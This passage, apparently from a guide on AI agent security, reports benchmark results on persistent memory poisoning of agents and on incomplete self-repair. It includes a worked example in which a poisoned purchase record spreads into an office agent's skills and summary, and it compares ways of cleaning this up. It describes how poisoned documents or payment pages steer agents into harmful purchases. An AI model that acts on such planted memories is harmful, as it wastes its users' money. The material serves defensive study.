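Agents can also try to clean their own memories. Promptfoo's catalogue lists the risks as *Persistent Agent Memory Poisoning and Incomplete Repair*, with measurements from MemSecBench. For that benchmark, Chen and colleagues built 310 cases, each with a harmful memory and a set of good ones that the agent needed to keep. They ran the cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or MiniMax-M3).

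The harmful memory entered storage and stayed there in 84.2% of cases, and it later led to the intended harm in 50.3%. The researchers then gave the agent the same general request to repair its memory in every case, so it had to find the harmful entry itself. The table divides the poisoned cases by outcome, with the last three rows calculated from the published averages.

| Outcome of the repair | Share of poisoned cases |
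|---|---|
| Harmful memory removed, all required good memories kept | 56.1% |
| Harmful memory removed, at least one good memory lost | 30.2% |
| Harmful memory still there, all good memories kept | 6.4% |
| Harmful memory still there, at least one good memory lost | 7.3% |

An operator who checked only whether the harmful memory was gone would count 86.3% of the repairs as successful, but more than a third of those repairs had damaged something else. The standard is strict, since losing even one of several required memories counts as a failure. Still, the losses could make the next attack easier. Sunil and colleagues found that correct records about a patient greatly weakened an attack on that patient's data, so an agent that deletes correct records along with the false one loses that protection.

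Sometimes it is better to correct an entry than to remove it. In another example from MemSecBench, a supplier's document contains payment instructions that are valid only until the end of June. The agent remembers the instructions but not the date, and in July it pays an old account. Adding the missing date would correct the memory without losing the history.

The results depended heavily on the combination of model, memory system and agent program. With GPT-5.5 and the A-MEM memory system, agents made a complete repair in 93.3% of poisoned cases on OpenClaw but only 24.0% on Hermes. A good result for a model or memory system in one product therefore doesn't carry over to another. Each combination was tested only once on each case, and a language model judged most of the outcomes, agreeing with human reviewers about 91% of the time. These limits could explain small differences, but not a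 69-point gap.

### Cleaning up after one bad record

These benchmark cases each followed one harmful idea. An agent that has been learning for weeks may have copied it into several places. Suppose the printer-paper agent records on 3 March that an order with the expensive seller succeeded. By the end of the month it has produced four more items:

- a skill for ordering paper, which always picks that seller
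- a skill for ordering toner, which copies this step from the paper skill
- a skill for bulk orders, which combines the bad record with two good ones about comparing pack sizes
- a summary of March, which calls the seller the usual supplier and also notes that the mail room closes at four

In March the agent also learns two unrelated facts: the accounts department's new order code and which toner fits the new printer. The office discovers the problem in April and has a snapshot from 2 March.

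| Item | Delete the record only | Trace and delete | Trace and rebuild | Restore the snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bad record | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Preference for the seller in three skills and the summary | Stays | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Advice on pack sizes and the mail room's hours | Kept | Lost from the skill and summary | Kept | Lost |
| Order code and toner type | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost |

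Deleting the record removes only one of the five affected items, so the agent will keep buying from the expensive seller. Poisoned skills in SkillJack could similarly outlast their source records.

Tracing finds the other four if the agent's software recorded what the agent used to make each one. The paper skill, the bulk-order skill and the summary came directly from the bad record, but the toner skill came from the paper skill, so a search that stopped after one link would miss it. Tracing would also miss the summary if the agent wrote it in its own words without recording its sources. In that case, the office could review everything the agent wrote after 3 March, or restore the snapshot.

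Deleting all five items also removes some good advice. The office can recover that advice by having the agent rebuild the bulk-order skill from the two good records, and the summary from March's other records. *Selective Revocation and Replay* tests this kind of recovery. In its most successful case, which involved travel, the system needed to withdraw only four items and repeat two of the steps that had written to memory. The paper presents this as a narrow result about memories stored in a form that software can inspect. If the agent has trained its weights on the bad record, the office needs to restore an earlier copy of the weights instead.

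A language model writes the rebuilt versions, so someone should check that the expensive seller hasn't reappeared in them. It would most likely return through the agent's order history. The office should keep the record of the April order with that seller because the accounts department needs it, but bar the agent from learning from it because the poisoned skill caused the order.

None of the four methods recovers the office's money. Someone has to ask the seller to cancel or refund the orders, and warn any colleague who copied the supplier's name from the March summary. The shop's payment page may also still be rigged, and if so, next month's order could teach the agent the same lesson.
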